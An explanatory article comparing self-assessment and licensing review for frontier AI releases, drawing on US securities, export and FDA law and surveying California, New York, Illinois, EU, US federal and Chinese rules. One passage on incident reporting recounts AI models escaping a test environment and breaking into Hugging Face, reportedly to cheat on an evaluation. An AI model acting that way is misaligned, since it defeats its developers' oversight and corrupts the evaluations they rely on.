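# Self-assessed compliance and licensing review in the regulation of frontier AI

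## What self-assessment and licensing review are

Self-assessment and licensing review are two ways for a law to control a risky activity. Under self-assessment, the firm decides for itself whether a rule covers or forbids what it plans, acts on that decision, and answers for it later if an authority or a court disagrees. Income tax mostly works this way, since taxpayers fill in their own returns and may be audited afterwards. Under licensing review, the law forbids the activity until an authority has examined and approved an application, as when a driver must pass a test before getting a licence. Lawmakers now face this choice for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which statutes define by training compute, developer revenue or capability. Much of the evidence on how the two regimes work in practice comes from older fields of US law that use both,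 namely securities, export control, and the regulation of drugs, medical devices and food.

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to release it next month. A law prohibits the release of any model that gives substantial help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. The developer's testers gave planning tasks to volunteers with no laboratory training. Some volunteers used the model and others used only a search engine, and those with the model did somewhat better on a few of the tasks. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether that amounts to "substantial help".

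Under self-assessment, the developer's own staff decide, on their own timetable, whether the law prohibits releasing a model. They interpret the prohibition and weigh test results that perhaps nobody outside the company has seen, then release the model or hold it back. If an authority later reads the same results differently, the company faces an investigation, a fine and perhaps an order to withdraw the model, though the authority ordinarily has to prove the breach. The public also bears some of the risk, because it lives with whatever people do with the model until an official objects. If anyone can download the model, an order to withdraw it may achieve very little. If the staff are too cautious and shelve a lawful model, no proceeding will reveal the mistake.

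Under licensing review, an official decides whether and when a model is released. The evidence still comes mostly from the developer, which has to assemble its test results into an application, but the official sees it before release and can ask for more. If the official has doubts, the release is delayed, and until there is a decision, the developer and the people who would have used the model are in the same position as if the licence had been refused. The developer can usually appeal a wrongful refusal, whereas a wrongful approval may have to be revoked, and the authority shares the blame for what happened in the meantime. Approval does not protect an applicant who lied. The US export rules, in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, treat a licence based on a false or misleading statement as void from the day of issue.

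Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the narrower term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before going further, then uses the test data to decide whether it may proceed. If officials grant a permit based only on a form and a fee, that is licensing review but not approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that approval regimes coexist in many fields with liability and other controls that operate after the fact, so adopting one does not rule out the other.

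Either regime can fail through over-compliance, evasion or gaming. Over-compliance means giving up or delaying lawful activity because the firm fears that an authority will find a breach, or because it cannot separate what is permitted from what is forbidden. A developer over-complies if it removes all knowledge of virology from a model, including what vaccine researchers could lawfully use. Evasion means doing what lawmakers meant the rule to cover while staying outside it, by breach, concealment, redesign or a self-serving reading. If the law applies only above a certain amount of training compute, a developer might stop just below that threshold and make up the lost capability by a method that the law does not count. Gaming means meeting the formal test, or producing evidence that meets it, without the safety that the test is supposed to show. For example, a developer might train a model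 to refuse the exact questions in the official test, while the model still answers the same questions when they are reworded.

### The forms in between

Few real regimes rely purely on either self-assessment, where a firm reports nothing to anyone, or licensing, where it must wait for a permit. Several arrangements lie in between, and they differ in whose judgment the law requires before the activity starts.

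- Notification. The firm tells the authority what it is doing and does not have to wait for an answer. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, had this form: developers of certain large models had to report test results to the government, with no approval attached.
- Notification with a waiting period. The firm tells the authority and then waits for a fixed time, during which officials may object. If they stay silent, the firm may go ahead.
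- Self-certification. The firm formally declares that it meets stated conditions, and the declaration is what entitles it to proceed. A false declaration is usually an offence in itself, so officials can punish it without showing that anyone came to harm.
- Third-party certification. An outside body, often a private company that the firm pays, examines the product and issues a certificate. Makers of higher-risk medical devices in the European Union need one from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has designated for the job, before they may sell.
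- Approval. The authority itself examines the application and has to say yes. Silence means no.

The order does not reflect how much each form burdens the firm. A waiting period can be a bigger obstacle than self-certification because it gives an official who dislikes the plan a chance to stop it. A procedure's official name is also not enough to identify its form, because some "notifications" in US law require a favourable finding from the agency before the firm can proceed.

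### Securities law

The Securities Act of 1933 prohibits the sale of a security unless a registration statement is in effect with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or an exemption applies. The Act's list of securities includes a flexible term, "investment contract", and the Supreme Court set out the test for it in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). Howey's company sold strips of Florida orange grove and offered with each strip a contract under which an affiliated company would tend the trees, sell the fruit and pass on the profits. The Court looked past the form of a land sale and held that an investment contract exists where people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A company that wants to sell digital tokens or shares in a racehorse asks its lawyers whether the Howey test is met, and they reason from the decided cases. Officials do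 not routinely apply the test in advance.

If the answer is yes and no exemption fits, the company files a registration statement describing its business, its finances and the offering. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), staff select which offerings to review by criteria they keep confidential. They may review the whole filing, only the financial statements, or only one or more particular issues. They send comments, and the company answers by letter and amends the filing where necessary. Once it has resolved every comment, it asks the SEC to declare the statement effective, and the sale can proceed. Staff publish the correspondence no sooner than 20 business days later. Staff do not judge whether the investment is a good one, so a bad business can register if it describes itself properly. The company remains responsible for the accuracy and completeness of its disclosures.

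By statute, a registration statement also takes effect 20 days after filing. Most companies include a delaying amendment, which Mondaq's *SEC Staff Address Questions on Pending Filings in Post-Government Shutdown Guidance* explains postpones effectiveness until the SEC declares it. The same article puts the staff's usual review period at 30 days. When a government shutdown closed the reviewing division, some companies removed the amendment and let the 20 days run. *Back in Business*, the law firm Winston & Strawn's account of the guidance that followed, adds that a company wanting an earlier date after the reopening had to restore the amendment first. Registration is therefore formally a notification with a waiting period, but in practice companies normally give up their right to proceed without a response from the SEC and wait for the staff.

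A company that claims an exemption from securities registration judges for itself whether it meets the conditions. The exemption for private offerings is based on the idea that some buyers do not need the protection of registration. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court made this exemption depend on whether the people receiving the offer could fend for themselves, and it put the burden of proof on the company. The SEC later set more definite conditions in Regulation D. Under Rule 506(b), a company that does not advertise may raise any amount from accredited investors and from up to 35 other buyers with enough financial experience to judge the deal. Accredited investors are mostly institutions and people above set levels of income or wealth. The company files a short notice within 15 days after the first sale.

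A company that is unsure whether a plan would break securities law may describe it in a letter to the SEC's staff and ask whether they would recommend enforcement action if it went ahead. A favourable reply is called a no-action letter. It covers only the facts in the request and does not bind the courts or private plaintiffs.

### Export control

Export control has a full licensing system, but exporters make most of the decisions themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the rules for commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. An exporter first determines where its item falls on the Commerce Control List. BIS describes three ways to do this: ask the manufacturer, classify the item oneself, or request an official classification. An exporter who self-classifies first checks that no other agency has exclusive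 jurisdiction, then searches the list's ten categories (such as electronics and computers), each with five product groups, for an entry whose technical parameters match the item. An item that matches no entry falls into a residual class, EAR99. Whether the export needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination, the customer and the intended use.

Even then, the shipment may qualify for a licence exception. The exporter does not apply for the exception, but by using it certifies that the shipment meets its terms. The electronic record that accompanies an export is also a form of self-certification. BIS treats it as a statement to the US government that the shipment is authorised, and a false statement may be a violation.

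CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes "catch-all" controls, dating from the early 1990s, that require a licence for any item, listed or unlisted, if the exporter has "knowledge" that it will go into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter cannot escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding finding out. The exporter therefore has to assess its customer and, in a sense, its own state of mind. Under BIS guidance (2024), an exporter that notices a warning sign, or "red flag", must find evidence that explains it, drop the deal, or apply for a licence. If the exporter ships anyway, knowing that the flag is unexplained, BIS will treat that as an aggravating factor in any enforcement case.

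BIS can also move a single firm from self-assessment to licensing review without writing a general rule. It sends the company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it now needs a licence for named items, customers, destinations or activities. The items may not have been controlled before. As the BIS guidance explains, the letter also states how to apply and what policy officials will use to review applications, and shipping without a licence after receiving the letter carries the same penalties as any other breach. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), chip companies received such letters in 2022, before the October rule that restricted a range of chip exports to China.

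BIS reviews licence applications on a set timetable. Within nine days of registering an application, officials check the classification and then ask for missing information, return the application because no licence is necessary, approve it, announce an intention to deny it, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and one that fails to give a reasoned answer in time is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through three interagency bodies and can reach the President. Officials must decide the case or refer it to the President within 90 days, although they can pause this deadline while the applicant answers questions, while US officials check on the foreign buyer, or while they wait for assurances from another government. If officials intend to deny a licence, they notify the exporter and give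 their reasons. The exporter has 20 days to respond and, once a denial becomes final, 45 days to appeal.

An exporter who wants an official view without applying for a licence can request a classification or an advisory opinion from BIS. Under BIS's published rules, an exporter requesting a classification must propose one and defend it on technical grounds, or explain what ambiguity prevented them from doing so. The answer is due in 14 days. An advisory opinion, due in 30 days, can cover whether a particular transaction needs a licence and whether BIS would be likely to grant one, but it does not commit BIS to granting it. For certain encryption products, exporters must submit a classification request before they can use the relevant licence exception.

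### Drugs, devices and food ingredients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses nearly the whole range of these forms, with drugs at the strict end. Federal law requires an approved marketing application before anyone ships a drug across state lines, according to FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, so a company that wants to send an experimental drug to doctors for a trial needs an exemption. To get one, it submits the results of animal studies, information on manufacturing, and the detailed plan of the trial, and then waits 30 days. The trial can begin once the 30 days have passed, and UNC's *IND Application Process*, a university guide, notes that the FDA does not typically send a letter of approval. The agency can stop all or part of a trial by imposing a "clinical hold". FDA's *IND Application Procedures* says that officials first try to settle the problem with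 the applicant, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, and that they can order the hold by telephone.

Carpenter and Ezell describe how a company gets permission to sell a drug. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in patients. The regulator follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then submits a very large dossier, including manufacturing data, and may not market the drug until the regulator has decided. After approval, the regulator can still demand further trials, collect reports of adverse events, change the label or take the drug off the market.

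FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that a medical device's route to market depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt from review before sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must independently demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The 510(k) procedure covers devices in between. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. A low-to-moderate-risk device with no predicate can instead take the De Novo route.

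A 510(k) submission is legally a notification, due at least 90 days before marketing, and its outcome is "clearance" rather than approval (Norden and Rosecrans, 2022). But a new device automatically belongs to the highest risk class, and needs premarket approval, unless it is substantially equivalent to an existing device, called a predicate. The average submission is now more than 1,000 pages, by the FDA's count. Since 1976 the agency has barred manufacturers from using 1,758 devices as predicates, most of them since 2012, and it can move a whole type of device into the class that needs full approval.

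Food ingredients are at the other end of the range. A new food additive needs the FDA's approval before sale. But a substance that is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) for its intended use is not legally a food additive, as *Your Review and Input Is Needed* (2026), a note by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, manufacturers have been free since 1958 to decide for themselves that a substance is GRAS, without telling the FDA. A company that makes this decision therefore also judges that its ingredient does not need FDA approval.

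A proposed rule, FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), would require companies to submit a notice each time they conclude that a substance is generally recognized as safe. The HHS summary describes a streamlined, time-limited route for substances already on the market. Comments are open until 9 December 2026. The rule would move food ingredients from self-assessment without notice to notification, but it would not require approval before sale, as Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) points out.

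### The coverage question

In every licensing regime, somebody has to conclude that an activity requires an application before an official can review one, and that person nearly always works for the firm. GRAS is an unusually clear example. The coverage question is whether the rule or licence requirement applies to the activity at all. Token sellers face it when they apply the Howey test, and exporters face it when they check the Commerce Control List.

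The FDA's licensing regime for medical devices includes some self-assessment. Whenever a manufacturer changes a cleared device, it must decide whether the change requires a new 510(k) submission. FDA guidance, including *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), helps manufacturers decide. If the manufacturer concludes that no submission is necessary, the FDA recommends that it record its reasons in enough detail for an FDA investigator to understand the change and the rationale, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)*.

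AI developers would often face the same problem, since they revise models after release. Carpenter and Ezell give the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one reason drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly. A drug regulator can identify a drug by its molecule, but a regulator of models would have to define when a revised version, or one that a customer has trained further, becomes a new model that needs its own licence. The developer would usually be the first to apply that definition.

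A self-assessing firm can often get an official opinion before it acts. The SEC issues no-action letters, BIS issues classifications, and the FDA has equivalents. A company unsure whether its product is a medical device can email the FDA. According to FDA training material, the agency generally replies within seven days with an informal yes or no, which is its best judgment and not a clearance. For a formal answer, the company can use section 513(g) of the statute. FDA Law Blog's *To 513(g) or not to 513(g)?* explains that anyone who asks is entitled to a written statement, within 60 days, of a device's classification and the requirements that apply to it. A firm can rely on such answers within limits that vary by procedure.

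A developer with ambiguous test results may well deal with an official under self-assessment, and will certainly consult its own lawyers under licensing. The regimes differ in whether review begins after the firm has acted, when the firm chooses to ask for it, or before the firm is allowed to act.

AI developers have already faced the question of whether US export controls cover their models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes how the rule added a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under the list entry 4E091. A developer can classify its own model or ask BIS to confirm that the control does not cover it. BIS can confirm this only if the model took fewer operations to train than it would take to train a model as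 capable as the most advanced published one. The threshold therefore moves whenever someone publishes a more capable model, and a classification that was right one month can be out of date the next.

In May 2025 the department told its staff not to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not completed the rulemaking needed to remove it. The law firm Pillsbury advises companies to assess their legal exposure for exports made in the meantime. They could arguably say they relied on the department's announcement, but the limitation period for violations is five years.

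## The rules frontier AI developers face at the end of 2026

No statute in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a frontier model domestically. As of December 2026, the developer usually decides whether a model is safe enough, and the rules mainly govern what it must document, publish and report. Since August, the European Commission has also been able to restrict or withdraw a model. The US government examines some models before release under a formally voluntary scheme. China does require clearance for AI services offered to the public.

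Much of the American and European law relies on safety frameworks, documents in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish these frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and identifies frameworks, transparency and incident reporting as the main elements of all three.

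| Regime | Who decides whether a model is covered | Who decides whether it is safe enough | What the developer files, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developer | Developer, under its own framework | Public report by the day of release; summaries of internal-use risk every three months; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Developer, under its own framework | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a disclosure statement before developing or operating a model | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
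| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, main duties from 2028) | Developer | Developer; an outside auditor checks compliance | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Developer first, but the Commission can overrule it | Developer, subject to the Commission's power to stop | Notice within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold; serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
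| US Executive Order 14409 | Government, by unpublished criteria | Developer, formally | Optional government access for up to 30 days before release | None under the order |
| China, public generative AI services | Developer first, then officials | Officials | Security assessment and filing before public launch | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

### California, New York and Illinois

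Of the three state laws, only California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force, having taken effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still showed in late October. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in early July 2026, takes effect the same day. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois requires developers to register in 2027 but does not require a framework or an audit until January 2028.

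The three laws all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, so a company can cross the threshold without training a model from scratch. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Companies that only use or build on somebody else's model are outside these duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. The firm advises clients to carry out an "applicability assessment", in which a company's own lawyers decide whether the laws cover it.

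Revenue is fairly easy for outsiders to check, but training compute may be known only to the developer. California's statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify and that let a company work out before training whether it will be covered.

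All three laws are concerned with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
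- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model does not count.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer sets the thresholds itself. In the earlier example, the developer's staff would compare the ambiguous test results on biological weapons with the company's own threshold, decide whether the existing safeguards are adequate, and release the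 model if they think so. The Act neither requires an official's approval nor gives any official the power to block the release.

The company must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify them as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Giving the model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as "deployment", so outside testing does not trigger the report.

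Most of the legal force comes from a developer's duty to follow its own framework. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state Attorney General can seek in court. The same ceiling applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty section does not cover smaller frontier developers, although some of the duties apply to them. A developer can change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a violation by promising little in its framework or by later revising promises that went too far.

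SB 53 is in this respect a mandatory law that rests on self-assessment. It also requires notification. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which in California the developer may set. The law protects covered employees who report a serious danger or a violation from retaliation, which gives officials a possible source of information besides the company's own filings.

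The developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. If an escape of that kind injures nobody, the developer has to decide whether it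 fits one of the remaining definitions. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to also require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still being trained or evaluated.

#### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In an accompanying memorandum, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's but has a shorter reporting deadline, a disclosure statement, and a regulator with the power to make rules.

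Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its significant owners and its contact people, though the regulator can ask for more information. The rule is written as a prohibition and resembles a licence, but in the terms used for older fields of law it is a notification requirement, because the right to operate does not depend on a finding that a model is safe. A developer that has not filed faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing.

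A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the statements, the incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal risk. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. They can send the internal-risk summaries less often than every three months only if the office agrees. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for a repeated violation, and again only the Attorney General can seek it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections in California's law.

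The rulemaking power could matter more than any of these differences. The department may adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the Act, whereas California gave its agency no comparable general authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's officials could therefore require more detailed filings without new legislation. Turning the filings into applications for approval would be a much larger step, and it is doubtful that the power to "implement" a transparency law authorizes it.

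#### What Illinois adds

Illinois is the first state to require an independent party to audit large developers every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

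The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. It gets unredacted access to all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read the material on the developer's premises and may forbid note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

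The NYU Stern Center describes this audit as a check on whether companies comply with their own standards. The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not ban release after a bad audit. The audit is at most third-party certification of the company's procedures, a weaker control than the European medical-device certificates that a manufacturer needs before it can sell. Even so, an outsider will have read the unredacted record, which possibly no one outside the company will have done under SB 53. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors in the short term, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence.

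The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities regulation. The state does not judge which models are good, just as the SEC does not judge which investments are good. The comparison is accurate for disclosure but not for timing, since companies registering securities normally wait for the SEC's staff before selling them, while a developer covered by the Illinois law can publish its report and release the model on the same day.

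All three states let developers meet some obligations by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one. In Illinois, this can cover the whole Act, but a developer that then fails to meet the designated standard breaches state law, as the law firm Thompson Coburn explains. The federal standard would also have to include independent audits, which Executive Order 14409 does not provide for. The federal government may instead try to displace the state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and a draft Senate bill would override them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

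### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than the American states. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU market from the most capable models, once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. The developer, or "provider" in the Act's terms, has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

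Again, the provider initially decides for itself whether its model is safe. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act does not set a level of risk above which a model may not go on sale.

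Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk. Under it, a signatory writes a framework with its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and undertakes not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. It also gives the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The provider can release the model without the office approving the report, so the procedure remains notification.

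The EU differs from California in what officials can do with the information. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and obtain access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

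The Commission still depends on what providers tell it, and a power to stop is of limited use if officials do not learn that something has gone wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends on one disputed definition, and that this uncertainty may partly explain why some incidents go unreported. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute favours interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and strengthening incentives for voluntary reports.

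The AI Act has another kind of self-assessment, which applies to finished AI systems rather than the models underneath them. Systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and education are classed as "high-risk" and have their own requirements. These apply to a frontier developer if it sells such a system itself. A provider can exempt a system that falls within one of the listed uses if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The provider must record its reasoning before the sale and give the record to national authorities if they ask. Authorities that disagree can make the provider comply with the high-risk requirements, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

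The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, still lets providers decide whether this exemption applies to their systems. The Commission had proposed to end the duty to enter exempted systems in an EU database, but the Council and Parliament restored it in their agreement of May 2026. The amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Even a provider that accepts that its system is high-risk will usually certify its own compliance, without an outside body.

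### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a framework under which developers of certain advanced models may give the federal government access before public release for a review of up to 30 days. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the review focuses on cyber capabilities and other national-security concerns, and that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting. The government was to develop benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models".

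A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three anonymous people familiar with the policy, who said it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The framework itself was not public. If the sources were right, the review leaves out the models that are hardest to withdraw after release. The article noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American products.

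The order is formally weaker than any provision of SB 53, because a developer that declines to take part breaks no law. The Federation of American Scientists sees reputation and public scrutiny as the only official reasons to cooperate. The 30-day period resembles the mandatory wait before an experimental drug trial, but AI developers are not required to observe it.

Other observers think the order has become a form of approval in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, although Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model. It lifted the controls on 30 June. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls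 the result "a licensing system in disguise", and *America should not imprison frontier AI*, in The Economist, states as fact that America "has started licensing AI releases".

Descriptions of the federal review as "licensing" are right about the pressure on developers, but they overstate how much of a procedure exists. A licence applicant can find out what to file and when to expect an answer, and a licence entitles it to proceed. Anthropic discovered that completing the federal review gives a developer no such entitlement. The review is closest to an optional notification with a waiting period, backed by a separate power that officials can use against one company at short notice. The review may be as hard to refuse as a mandatory one for a developer that expects officials to use that power, and it lacks the deadlines and appeals of ordinary export licensing.

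### China's clearance of public services

China has run a system of clearance before release since 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August that year. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials have read that condition broadly to include general-purpose chatbots.

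The filing requirement is in practice an approval requirement, because a provider cannot launch its service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. The provider first submits its assessment to the regulator's provincial branch, where officials examine the documents and test the service. The national office then decides whether to accept the filing, and a lack of response does not count as acceptance. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have passed, and counted 302 by the end of 2024. Companies that build an application on a model that has already passed can use a simpler provincial registration.

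A technical document from February 2024 set out unusually concrete tests for the assessment. It asked the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer, which directly limits over-compliance. The provider must also sample its training data and exclude sources that contain too much illegal or harmful material.

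The Measures set no fines of their own. Officials apply the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws set no penalty, the Measures allow officials to issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service.

China's experience shows that a government can clear hundreds of generative AI services before launch. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the 31 risks are mostly about content, including political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights. The Measures also exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory doesn't need clearance under them to train a dangerous model and use it internally. California's law does require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, though it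 doesn't require official approval.

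## The case for letting developers judge for themselves

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new Mythos model to the public for now, because in-house tests had shown it could find and exploit security flaws in much of the world's software. The next month Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon softened the remark, and in June it issued an executive order that expressly did not require licenses. By then several think tanks had published their reasons for leaving release decisions to developers.

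Daniel Castro gave the Center for Data Innovation's view in May 2026 in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. The American Enterprise Institute published *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) the same month. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued from the example of drug regulation in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, and the Cato Institute has published a series of articles on the subject. All of them oppose a general requirement for approval before release, but they disagree about how much new law to add in its place.

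### Developers know their models best

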